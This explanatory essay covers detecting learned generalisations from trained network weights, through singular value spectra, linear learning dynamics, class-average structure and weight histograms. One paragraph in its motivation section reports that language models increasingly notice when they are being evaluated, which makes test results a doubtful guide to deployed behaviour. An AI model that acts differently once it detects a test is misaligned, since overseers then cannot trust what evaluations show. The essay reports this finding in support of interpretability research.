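# Detecting learned generalisations from the weight distributions of trained neural networks

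## What a learned generalisation is and where weights could show it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. A training procedure starts with random weights and repeatedly makes small changes to them until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Whatever the network has learned is then somewhere in the weights, which are stored as long tables of decimal numbers. Weight analysis is the attempt to work out from these numbers what the network learned, without running it on any input.

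A learned generalisation is a rule or feature that applies to many inputs or several classes, including inputs absent from the training data. For example, a network trained on photographs may learn that fur suggests an animal. The network may instead memorise particular training photographs, storing the right answer for each without a rule that covers them.

### Layers, scores and training

A network works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b:

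y = Wx + b

Each entry of y is a weighted sum of the entries of x, with weights from one row of W. The unit that computes this sum is called a neuron. Most layers then apply a nonlinear function to the result, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without these nonlinear functions, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication.

The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights per class. The row for "car" is the class vector of cars. The car score is the sum of the previous layer's outputs, weighted by that row, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. In the invented example that follows, the last layer has three classes and no added constants, and the earlier layers output 1 for each of five features that a photograph contains and 0 for each that it lacks.

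| Class vector | wheels | windows | fur | pointed ears | long snout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A photograph of a cat shows fur and pointed ears, so it scores −1 for car, 3 for cat and 2 for dog. Fur has a weight of 2 for both cat and dog. This shared weight is a small example of cross-class structure, which is anything in a network that relates several classes.

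Real weights come from gradient descent. A loss function L measures how wrong the network's scores are on a batch of training examples, and calculus gives the slope of L with respect to every weight. The procedure then moves each weight a small step downhill:

W ← W − η · ∂L/∂W

where η is the step size. Training repeats this thousands or millions of times. The random starting values and the random order of the examples both depend on a number called the seed, so two runs with different seeds end at different weights even when everything else is the same.

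One more piece of mathematics comes up constantly. Any matrix splits into a sum of simple pieces, and the singular value decomposition is the standard way to split it:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u, and a non-negative number σ, its singular value. The piece multiplies the input's component along v by σ and adds that amount of u to the output. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. These directions are called the singular vectors, and the list of singular values is called the spectrum.

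The singular values of the table above are 3.23, 1.88 and 1.00. In this toy example, the largest corresponds to the broad distinction between animals and cars. Its input direction is mostly fur, and its output direction raises cat and dog together and lowers car. The smallest corresponds to the finer distinction between cats and dogs, and its input direction contrasts pointed ears with a long snout.

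### How well a network generalises, and by what rule

"Generalisation" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It often means accuracy on new data, such as how many of a thousand new photographs a network gets right. It can also mean the rule the network uses to get them right.

Suppose a second car classifier is identical to the one in the table except that the car's weight of 2 is on windows instead of wheels. Ordinary photographs of cars show both features, so both networks give them a car score of 2 and have the same accuracy on a test set of such photographs. If deep snow hides a car's wheels, the window network still gives it a car score of 2, but the wheel network gives all three classes a score of zero and can't classify it. An open wooden cart has wheels but no windows, so only the wheel network classifies it as a car.

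Real networks seldom learn such pure rules. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced the connections inside InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found a car detector that combines wheels and windows. But experiments give good support to the general point that equally accurate networks may have learned different rules. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training set-up underspecified when it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fifty times on the photo collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, accuracy fell to 19.7%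 and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

Pixelation shows that the networks differ but does not identify the difference. D'Amour and colleagues came closer to identifying a rule in their experiment with BERT, a language model. They pretrained five copies and fine-tuned each one twenty times to judge how similar two sentences are. All the resulting models agreed well with human judges, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They then measured how strongly each model linked professions to men or women, and compared those links with the real share of women in each profession. These correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some models relied on a gender stereotype far more than others, and this was almost undetectable from their scores on the main task.

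Several statistics of singular values are meant to predict accuracy, but such a statistic could rank networks perfectly by accuracy and still carry no information about wheels and windows. Most published weight statistics address how well a network generalises, so an analyst who wants to know which rule it learned needs further evidence.

### Why anyone would work without inputs

The obvious way to tell the two car classifiers apart is to show them a car in the snow. This test takes ten seconds and, where it is possible, gives better evidence than any reading of the weights. However, someone has to think of testing the classifiers on snow.

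In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Two copies that they compared closely gave about equally reliable probabilities for every camera type in the training data, but differed in reliability on a type that the training data lacked. An examiner without pictures from that camera would have had no reason to prefer one copy to the other. Tests miss even more when a system has a wide range of uses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model into every possible environment, so developers depend on proxies. Outsiders are at a further disadvantage because many companies that publish a model's weights do not disclose its training data, which would be the natural place to look for a revealing input.

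Advanced language models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, a difficulty that image classifiers never posed. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) described a pre-release test in which, in 96% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It is less clear how much this distorts the results. OpenAI found that models that reasoned a lot about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they notice a test. In either case, behaviour measured in tests is a doubtful guide to behaviour elsewhere.

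*Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) starts from the fact that a network's weights and architecture together fully specify what it does on every possible input. If the network has learned a rule about wheels, that rule is somewhere in the full set of weights. But nobody can take in millions or billions of numbers at once, so analysts summarise them, and a summary may leave out the rule they were looking for.

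### Three levels of summary

A weight distribution is a statistical description of a set of weights. It can describe all the entries of a matrix, the weights of one class, or the spectrum.

The crudest description is a histogram of all the entries. For the table above, it consists of nine zeros, three 2s, two 1s and one −1. A histogram shows how large the weights are and how many are near zero, but not where they are in the matrix. Randomly shuffling the fifteen numbers leaves the histogram unchanged, although the shuffled matrix will probably classify nothing correctly and cats and dogs may no longer share any feature.

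Keeping each class vector separate restores part of what the histogram loses, because the analyst now knows which weights produce which score. If the analyst also keeps the order of the entries, they can compare classes. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For cat and dog it is 0.8, and for car and either animal it is −0.4. The web article *Quantifying class relationships by training DNN classifiers* similarly treats correlations between class vectors as a record of which classes the network represents as similar. The cosine doesn't show why two classes are similar. It would still be 0.8 for cat and dog if the shared weight were on grass in the background rather than on fur. Class vectors also exist only in the output layer, because the rows of a hidden layer do not correspond to classes.

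The spectrum can be computed for every layer. It shows how many directions a matrix amplifies and how strongly. This depends on how the entries are arranged, so shuffling them usually changes the spectrum, although the histogram stays the same. The spectrum does not include the directions themselves. An analyst who has only the values 3.23, 1.88 and 1.00 can tell that one contrast dominates this layer, but not that the contrast is between animals and cars.

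The matrices of the two car classifiers differ only by a swap of the first two columns, so their histograms, class vector lengths, angles between class vectors, and spectra are identical. Only the singular vectors and the raw entries differ, and the difference is just a weight in column one instead of column two. To connect that weight to wheels, the analyst must know what the earlier layers put into column one.

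The example is contrived. In a real network, wheels and windows would differ in how often they appear and how hard they are to detect, and training might well produce weights of different sizes. The example proves that two rules can share all these statistics, but experiments are needed to find out how often they do.

### From a statistic to a claim about behaviour

An analyst needs two inferences to get from a cosine of 0.8 to a conclusion such as "this network will take an unfamiliar furry animal for a cat or a dog". The first is that the network has a fur feature which both classes use. The second is that this feature determines the network's answer on actual photographs. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar chain, in which patterns in the data shape structure inside the model and that structure determines how the model generalises.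 The paper presents this as a position to argue for and acknowledges that the mathematics connecting structure to generalisation is still missing, so each inference needs its own evidence.

To infer structure from a number, the analyst needs a baseline, the value expected if the structure were absent. A cosine of 0.8 between two classes is remarkable if unrelated classes score near zero, but not if every pair in the network scores 0.8. The analyst also has to know something about the neurons on either side of the weights. *Visualizing Weights*, an article on methods for displaying them, warns that weights in a vacuum are not very interesting and that the hard part is finding out what the values represent. Olah and colleagues examined a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they found no visual property that these share. Strong weights from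 such a neuron to a cat class and a car class would make the two class vectors more similar, but an analyst who inferred a rule about cats and cars would be wrong.

Language models make the same mistake when asked to interpret weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that a model given raw parameters estimated local statistics, including the scale of the initial random values, with few errors. But its explanations of the patterns drew on prior knowledge of datasets and software defaults rather than on the parameters.

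The mathematician Sumio Watanabe, quoted by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, raises a more principled doubt about this step. He holds that a parameter in a model of this type has no uniquely determined role, so checking the parameters cannot settle whether the model learned what its designer intended. This seems right as a warning against reading weights in isolation, and the column swap is a simple example. It is harder to reconcile with the work of Olah and colleagues, who could read a procedure for detecting curves directly off the weights of InceptionV1 once somebody had identified the neurons.

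Inferring behaviour from structure can fail even when the structure is real. Suppose a network identifies cars by their wheels and windows, and either is enough on its own. Any competent analyst will find the wheel feature, but deleting it changes no answer on ordinary photographs, which show both. Only running the network with and without the feature shows whether it matters and on which images.

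The work on curve detectors shows how much evidence a modest claim can need. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. Four involve running the network. The team generated images and collected photographs that activate the neurons, tested them on artificial curves, and rotated pictures until one neuron stopped firing and its neighbour started. The other three concern the weights. The researchers traced how earlier neurons build the detector, checked that later neurons use it to detect shapes such as circles, and set all the weights by hand from their own understanding, producing a detector that behaved much like the original. They still could not rule out that the neurons also respond, rarely or weakly, to something other than curves.

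## How training writes relations between classes into the weights

A network's weights start out random, so any relation between classes found in them later must have arisen during training. Two mathematical derivations explain how. One follows a very simple network throughout training, and the other describes the weights of realistic classifiers, but only once training has settled down.

### Learning in a linear network

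The simple network comes from *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), which set out to explain why children tell animals from plants before they tell birds from fish. It has two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, and no nonlinear functions. It receives an item, such as a canary, and has to output the item's properties, such as being able to fly. The single matrix W₂W₁ could compute the same outputs, but the second layer changes how the network learns.

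The theory needs two summaries of the training data. The matrix M records how strongly each input goes with each output, and the matrix X records how strongly the inputs go with one another. If the training steps are small, the weights follow two equations:

τ · dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(M − W₂W₁X)

τ · dW₂/dt = (M − W₂W₁X)W₁ᵀ

Time t counts passes through the training data, and τ is a constant that grows as the step size shrinks. The bracketed term, which is the same in both equations, is the network's remaining error. Each layer changes by this error multiplied by the other layer, so when both layers are close to zero, both barely change even if the error is large.

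These equations are hard to solve in general, so Saxe and colleagues simplify. They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated, which makes X the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere). They also split M into its singular pieces, or modes, each with a singular value s. If the weights start small and already line up with these modes, the modes do not interfere with one another. The strength a with which the network reproduces a given mode then obeys a much simpler equation:

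τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first because a is small, and slow again at the end because s − a is small. In between it is fast. The exact solution is an S-shaped curve that starts at a₀ and levels off at s:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Suppose the mode starts at a small strength ε and counts as learned once it is within ε of s. The learning time is then approximately

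t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

The learning time depends mostly on the s in front of the logarithm, so a mode with twice the singular value takes a little over half the time to learn. In a network with only one weight matrix, the equation is τ · da/dt = s − a and the learning time is τ ln(s/ε). Here s appears only inside the logarithm, so the network learns all its modes at about the same time. The two-layer network learns stronger modes first because its layers multiply each other.

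### Canary, salmon, oak and rose

A small example shows what the modes are. Four items have seven properties between them:

| Property | canary | salmon | oak | rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Saxe and colleagues simulated a network on this pattern of ones and zeros, multiplied by a constant. Each item has its own input, which is 1 for that item and 0 for the others. Summing over the four items, rather than averaging, makes X equal to the identity matrix and M equal to the table.

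The modes of this table are contrasts between items. The contrast between animals and plants multiplies the canary and salmon columns by ½ and the oak and rose columns by −½, then adds them. The sum is 0 for "grows", 1 for "moves", −1 for "has roots", and ½ or −½ for each of the other four properties. The squares of these numbers add up to 3, so the singular value is √3. The same calculation with ½ for every item gives √7. With ε = 0.01, the learning times are as follows.

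| Mode | Singular value | Time with two layers | Time with one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four items together | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 2.1τ | 5.6τ |
| animals against plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 3.0τ | 5.2τ |
| canary against salmon | 1 | 4.6τ | 4.6τ |
| oak against rose | 1 | 4.6τ | 4.6τ |

The two-layer network first learns what all the items have in common, then the division into animals and plants, and finally the individual items. When it can separate animals from plants but can't yet distinguish canaries from salmon, it temporarily overgeneralises, applying the properties of each to both. If every mode starts at a strength of 0.01, the output for "salmon flies" climbs to about 0.3 at 1.8τ and then falls back to zero. The one-layer network never makes this mistake, because each of its outputs moves steadily towards the right value.

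The theory also gives the two weight matrices separately:

W₁ = R√A Vᵀ and W₂ = U√A Rᵀ

Here V and U contain the input and output directions of M, and A contains the current strengths a. R is a rotation of the hidden layer that depends on the random start, so two networks with different seeds have different entries in W₁. Each column of W₁ corresponds to one item, and the angles between columns are the same in both networks because a rotation preserves angles. At the end of training, the cosine between canary and salmon is 0.37, and between canary and oak it is 0.14. At 2τ, before the network has properly separated the two animals, these cosines are 0.71 and 0.24. An analyst who knew which column belonged to which item could tell from W₁ alone that the network represents canary and salmon as related.

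This holds only if the weights start small. In general, replacing R in W₁ with any invertible matrix Q, and Rᵀ in W₂ with Q⁻¹, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but most choices of Q change the angles. Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks to compute the same function. The similarities between items in the hidden layer were nearly identical across each pair when the networks started from small weights, but not when they started from large ones. The relations in a layer can therefore depend on the initial weights as well as on the function the network computes.

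### What the spectrum leaves out

Now suppose that "moves" and "has roots" are replaced in the table, and the network has to learn instead that canaries and oaks live in woods and that salmon and roses are pink. Each item still shares one property with all the others and one with a single partner, and has one of its own, so the singular values are again √7, √3, 1 and 1, and the learning times are the same. The regrouping appears only in the singular vectors, where the √3 mode now contrasts canary and oak with salmon and rose.

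The spectrum alone does not even show that the items form groups. Four items that share no properties, and have seven, three, one and one properties respectively, would produce exactly the same singular values. The column lengths rule this case out, because every item in the table above has three properties and every column therefore has length √3. If no two items shared a property, all four singular values would be √3, and if every pair overlapped equally, three of the four would be equal. The actual values fit neither case, so some pairs must overlap more than others.

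When two singular values are equal, their vectors are ambiguous, because any mixture of the two directions is an equally valid answer. Only the plane that contains both directions is meaningful. For example, "canary against salmon" and "oak against rose" both have a singular value of 1, so software may return "canary and oak against salmon and rose" as one of the two directions, although nothing in the original table links canaries to oaks.

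Saxe and colleagues prove that broader categories have larger singular values when properties pass down a family tree with occasional random changes, much as species inherit traits. But they also construct hierarchies in which narrow categories have the larger values. This happens when neighbouring categories are opposites of each other instead of merely different.

A category may also be too faint to leave any mark. Saxe and colleagues consider a category of K items and L features hidden in a noisy table of N items and F features. A feature is present with probability p inside the category and q outside it. They define the category's coherence as

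(p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) · KL/√(NF)

If a category's coherence is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category at all. This threshold is fairly easy to exceed. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of about 1.26 when the first factor is 1, so the network can learn it.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The exact solution assumes a linear network, small training steps, uncorrelated inputs, and small initial weights that are equally strong in both layers and line up with the data. Later work has removed several of these assumptions, but usually only one or two at a time.

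The alignment assumption looks the least natural, since real training starts from random directions. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) start one layer at zero and give the other random directions with a small overall scale ρ. They prove that the singular directions of W₂W₁ first turn towards those of the data within a fixed time, while the singular values and the loss hardly change. The singular values then start to grow, largest first, after a time proportional to ln(1/ρ). By time t = k·ln(1/ρ), the network has learned the singular values above 1/(2k), if it has enough hidden neurons. This justifies the alignment assumption, because the directions are in place before the values grow. Early in training, the singular vectors may therefore be informative before the spectrum is. Martin and colleagues still assume uncorrelated inputs, and they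 study how a network fits its training data, not how it performs on new data.

Whether the two layers start with equal strength matters more. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) solves the equations for layers that start with unequal strengths, again with uncorrelated inputs. The imbalance helps determine whether the network develops new internal features (rich learning) or fits the data while its internal features hardly change (the lazy regime). Small initial weights don't guarantee rich learning if one layer is much stronger than the other.

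Lazy learning can be hard to detect from a network's weights. Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, trained a nonlinear network with 1,500 hidden neurons on 2,000 artificial examples whose correct outputs depended mainly on one direction in the input. Full-batch gradient descent at a learning rate of 5, which is small in their scaling, reached an R² of 0.64, where 1 would be perfect prediction, and left the spectrum of the weights unchanged. Stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 22 reached 0.76. One value in the spectrum then stood apart from the rest, and its singular vector lined up with the important direction. Since the first network learned without a change in its spectrum, an unremarkable spectrum is weak evidence that a network has learned no rule.

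Other papers deal with the training procedure. In *saddle-to-saddle* training, the loss stays level for long stretches and drops sharply between them, as it does when a network learns one mode at a time. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) adds the noise of random batches and allows more layers, but still assumes aligned and balanced weights. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) drops the requirement of small steps. It proves that if every layer starts as the same multiple of the identity matrix, the singular vectors stay fixed throughout training and only the singular values change.

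Linearity is the hardest assumption to give up. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, use the fact that a ReLU network is linear for any set of inputs that activate the same neurons. They replace the network with several linear pathways, each active for certain inputs, and apply the linear theory to each pathway. In a small test on an artificial classification problem, a ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons closely followed the faster of two such models. In a larger task, the network had to give properties of objects, some of which depended on the context. It used overlapping pathways that were active in several contexts, rather than a separate group of neurons for each context. One weight matrix can therefore hold several sets of relations that apply to different inputs, and a spectrum of the whole matrix would mix them. The method still requires the weights to line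 up with the data, and it assumes we already know which pathway is active for which input.

No general theory covers deep nonlinear networks. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), no one has yet proved that such networks learn in stages throughout training.

### Class averages in the weights of a classifier

The four-item example also differs from an image classifier in where the relations between classes come from. In the example, canary and salmon are related because the correct output for both includes "moves". The correct output for a photograph of a cat is usually 1 for cat and 0 for every other class, so all classes are equally different in the labels. Any relation between cats and dogs has to come from the photographs. The theory can't explain much about this, because it assumes inputs without the correlations that real photographs contain.

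Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, takes a different approach that works for nonlinear classifiers and correlated inputs. The derivation requires weight decay, a training penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. For one layer with weight matrix W, the slope of the loss is then

average of δhᵀ + λW

where the average runs over all training examples and λ is the strength of the weight decay. The vector h contains the features that enter the layer for one example. The vector δ is that example's error signal, meaning the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output. When training has settled, the total slope is zero, and rearranging gives

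W = −(1/λ) · average of δhᵀ

Weight decay continually shrinks the weight matrix, so only the components that training examples keep adding back can remain. Each example adds a rank-one matrix, the outer product of its error signal and its features.

Grouping the examples by class splits this average in two. One part uses only the average error signal and the average features of each class:

W_class = −(1/λ) · average over classes of δ_c h_cᵀ

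The other part comes from differences between examples of the same class. With ten classes, W_class is a sum of ten pieces, so it has at most ten non-zero singular values. If these are large enough, they should be separate from the continuous range of smaller values that random weights also produce. The class averages reflect relations between classes. For example, if cats and dogs have similar average features, then h_cat and h_dog point in similar directions, and some singular vectors will combine the two classes.

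To test whether W_class causes the outliers, Papyan computes W_class, removes all of its input and output directions from W, and looks at the spectrum again. He calls this a knockout, and he attributes any outlier that disappears to the class averages. He applied it to networks with eight layers and 2,048 neurons in each hidden layer, trained on standard image datasets, and compared the 150 largest singular values before and after. About as many values as there were classes dropped sharply, and the rest hardly changed. The largest outlier came from the average of all classes. No outliers were visible in the early layers, but they emerged from the bulk in layers closer to the output.

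He judged the result by looking at plots, but it is hard to explain by chance. Ten random directions in a 2,048-dimensional space would capture only about half a percent of any particular singular vector, so removing them would barely change the outliers.

The derivation is less secure than the experiment. The networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values to a standard range, but Papyan leaves it out of the equations for simplicity. With batch normalisation, multiplying all of a hidden neuron's weights by a constant doesn't change its output. Weight decay can then shrink the weights without worsening the predictions, so no non-zero weights satisfy the equation exactly, and the formula can only be an approximation in those layers.

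Computing δ and h requires running the network on training examples, so someone who has only the weights can count the outliers but cannot do the knockout that connects them to classes.

### What "cross-class" means in Papyan's work

Papyan's "cross-class" pairs consist of an example's actual class and a class it might have had, although his paper's title seems to suggest features that several classes share. For a photograph of a cat, he computes the gradient that training would have produced if the label had been "dog", and he does the same for every other label. He then averages the gradients for each label over all the photographs in a class, which gives one vector for every pair of classes.

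Papyan finds clear traces of these pairs in the spectra of gradients and error signals. With C classes, a small separate cluster of about C² values lies between the bulk and the main outliers. He reports no such cluster for weights, where his knockouts identify only the class averages and the variation within classes. This fits his formula, in which the weights depend on the errors from the actual labels and the imagined labels do not appear. His result is good evidence that classes leave traces in the weights, but it does not identify a feature that cats and dogs share.

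After the overall average was subtracted, the average features of different classes were closer to perpendicular in deeper layers. Neural collapse, in which all classes end up equally far apart, is the extreme case. The layers with the clearest class outliers are therefore those where the classes resemble one another least. An analyst interested in relations between classes may have to look at earlier layers, where the outliers are still inside the bulk.

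Papyan argues that eigenvalues reflect the class structure but do not explain it, and recommends measuring the class averages directly. The structure can also fail to show up in the eigenvalues. If the class averages are small, their singular values stay inside the bulk, although the averages can still be measured. If there are more classes than the layer has dimensions, no separate group of outliers can form.

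### Relations between words in a language model

Language models have an extremely large number of classes. Each word or word fragment that the model can produce is a class with its own output vector, and there are far more classes than dimensions. Counting outliers is no use here, but comparing the vectors of a few chosen words is still possible.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, did this with Gemma 2B, a small Google language model whose output vectors have 2,048 dimensions. They point out that the theory of Saxe and colleagues covers networks trained on given labels and does not model the distribution of the data, so it does not apply to systems that learn from which words appear together. Their own derivation starts from word2vec, an older method that uses this information to represent words as vectors. They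 assume that two words appear together more often the closer they are in a tree of "is a" relations, in which an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. For a regular tree with two branches at every fork, they prove that the strongest direction in the word vectors has the same sign for every word. The directions that separate groups come next, from the broadest division to the finest.

This order matches the four-item example and also appears in Gemma's output weights. For a small tree of organisms, the second direction separates animals from plants, and the next two divide birds from fish and flowers from trees. In theory these two are equally strong and can mix, so Nava and Wyart compare whole sets of leading directions instead of matching them one by one. They sampled up to 5,000 trees of fifteen words for each starting word. On average, the leading directions in both word2vec and Gemma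 agreed with the prediction much better than they did with the words randomly shuffled. The mathematics covers only word2vec and has not yet been fully extended to how language models train.

Earlier researchers had noticed that the step from a general concept to a more specific one, such as from animal to bird, is nearly perpendicular to the vector of the general concept. They took this as a sign that language models organise concepts so that the models can change one without disturbing another. Nava and Wyart reproduce the pattern with a model built only from word statistics. A hierarchy in the output weights is therefore good evidence that the training text contained one, but much weaker evidence that the language model uses it as a rule.

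## Histograms of weights and the baselines to compare them with

Weight analysis usually begins with a histogram of the entries of each layer. The plot takes seconds, needs no training data, and exposes gross faults such as a layer whose weights are all zero. Four numbers summarise its shape, where each average runs over all the entries w of a matrix:

mean μ = average of w

variance σ² = average of (w − μ)²

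skewness = average of ((w − μ)/σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((w − μ)/σ)⁴

Skewness is 0 for a symmetric histogram, such as that of a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Kurtosis shows how much of the variance comes from rare, extreme weights, and is 3 for a Gaussian (some authors subtract the 3). If one weight in a thousand is ten times as large as the standard deviation of the others, the kurtosis rises from 3 to about 11.

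### Most histograms look alike

In *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models*, Si, Jiang and Shen (2025) examined nine large models for language, images or both, including LLaMA-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. The mean weight was practically zero, the skewness rounded to 0.00 in every model, and the average kurtosis ranged from 2.83 to 3.33. They concluded that the weights are Gaussian.

However, before computing the skewness and kurtosis, they discarded every weight more than three standard deviations from the mean. A Gaussian trimmed this way keeps 99.73% of its entries and has a kurtosis of 2.83 instead of 3. Only one of the nine models, LLaVA-NeXT, matches both numbers. The other eight kept between 99.18% and 99.51%, so they have roughly two to three times as many extreme weights as a Gaussian would.

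Those extreme weights can matter a great deal. *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (Ye, Tian and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work in which removing a few very large weights from Llama-7B destroyed its ability to generate text. In the example with one huge weight per thousand, trimming would bring the kurtosis back down from 11 to about 2.9, and a reader given only that figure couldn't tell that the huge weights existed.

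Ye and colleagues compared seven models from the Llama, SmolLM2 and Qwen families and also found roughly Gaussian histograms centred on zero, which differed mainly in width. Each layer of these models contains seven types of weight matrix, whose standard deviations form a profile that is similar within a family and different between families. The profile can help identify where a model came from, but it probably reflects the architecture and training recipe more than any particular rule the model learned. The plots also can't show whether the tails are Gaussian, because they used only 2,000 weights per matrix type, and a Gaussian would put only about five of those beyond three standard deviations.

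Large language models might have similar histograms because they learn from similar text. Kurtenbach and Shamir (2025), in *An open dataset of neural networks for hypernetwork research*, offer a cleaner comparison. They trained 10,000 copies of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, with a thousand copies for each of ten tasks, such as telling churches or golf balls from everything else. They compared the histograms using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 (or 0.69, depending on the units) for distributions that do not overlap. Between tasks it averaged 0.02 in the last convolutional layer and 0.09 in the output layer, so networks trained on different tasks had almost the same histograms.

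Kurtenbach and Shamir gave a simple statistical classifier all 91,481 parameters of a network, and it identified the network's task 72% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The weights therefore contain information about the task. But the tasks also differed in difficulty. The average tench network recognised 59% of the photographs of tench (a fish), while the average chainsaw network recognised only 7% of the chainsaws. Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *On Learnable Parameters of Optimal and Suboptimal Deep Learning Models* that accurate and failed networks can have visibly different histograms, so some of the classifier's accuracy may come from differences in how well the networks learned.

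### One histogram, many functions

Si and colleagues go further and argue that the weights behave like independent draws from a single Gaussian. A histogram can't show that the weights are independent, because sorting the entries of a Gaussian matrix from smallest to largest makes each entry easy to predict from its neighbours but leaves the histogram unchanged.

Shuffling a network's weights keeps their histogram but changes their arrangement, so it directly tests how much the arrangement matters. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) shuffled the weights of image classifiers after 500 or 2,000 training steps, either within each layer or across the whole network. In both cases, the shuffled networks then performed no better than networks that started from the original random weights. If only the distribution of the weights mattered, the shuffled networks would have kept the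 advantage gained from those early steps.

Qiu and Suda (2020) ran the reverse experiment in *Train-by-Reconnect*, training networks so that each neuron's final weights are a rearrangement of its random starting weights. They store the starting weights and train normally for a while. Then they put the starting values back in the order of the trained ones, so that the largest starting weight goes where the largest trained weight was, and so on down. They repeat this until training ends, so every neuron finishes with exactly the histogram it started with.

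On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one such network reached a test error of about 0.24%, slightly better than ordinary training. In other experiments, ordinary training usually did slightly better. Qiu and Suda also tried a network with no hidden layer in which 40% of the weights were zero and all the others were 0.08. Rearrangement alone brought it to about 85% accuracy. Because rearrangement doesn't change the weights' values, the histogram has the same two spikes whether or not the network can recognise digits.

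*Neural Networks Trained by Weight Permutation are Universal Approximators* (2024) proves that a network with suitable random starting weights can approximate any continuous function of one variable just by rearranging them. In the paper's experiments, however, this failed with some common initialisations. Rearranging weights does not change their histogram, so a single histogram can be compatible with every such function.

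Ordinary training changes the histogram. In the small networks studied in *What generic regularities exist in trained vs. untrained networks?*, a working notebook, the distribution broadens and its tails lengthen during training. But this shows only that the weights have moved. Separate histograms for each neuron would not help much either, because when Qiu and Suda sorted the incoming weights of each of 4,096 neurons in VGG16, a trained image classifier, the sorted lists were almost identical.

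### One function, many weights

Very different weights can also compute exactly the same function. Take two layers with a ReLU between them and, for simplicity, no added constants:

y = W₂ ReLU(W₁x)

The hidden neurons have no natural order. Swapping two rows of W₁ and the corresponding two columns of W₂ leaves every output unchanged. A network with only 15 hidden neurons has about 1.3 trillion equivalent orderings.

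NeuroData's *Trying to learn distributions on NNs trained on the same task* shows the effect of ignoring this. The experiment averaged the weights of eight networks of that size, each trained to recognise small images of digits with an accuracy between 94% and 97%. The averaged network was right only 27% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Hidden neuron 1 might respond to a loop in one network and to a vertical stroke in another, and the average of the two detects neither. After an algorithm reordered the hidden neurons to match those of the best network, the averaged network's accuracy was 71%.

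Ordering is therefore a large part of the problem but not all of it. The matched weights were still not highly correlated, and 71% is well below the accuracy of any of the original networks. Reordering has worked better in other experiments. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports that separately trained networks are usually in the same or similar low-loss regions once their neurons have been reordered.

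ReLU networks have a further symmetry because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive number c. Multiplying all of a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 therefore leaves the output unchanged. If every entry of W₁ comes from the same Gaussian, rescaling half of the neurons in this way raises the kurtosis of W₁ from 3 to about 5.9 without changing the function the network computes. Llama models do not use ReLU, but an equivalent rescaling works between two of the matrices in their feed-forward layers.

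Rescaling neurons changes a layer's histogram and spectrum, but reordering them does not. The usual remedy is to bring every neuron to a standard scale before measuring. Weight decay also reduces the ambiguity in scale. Its penalty on a neuron is smallest when the incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares, so training tends towards that scale.

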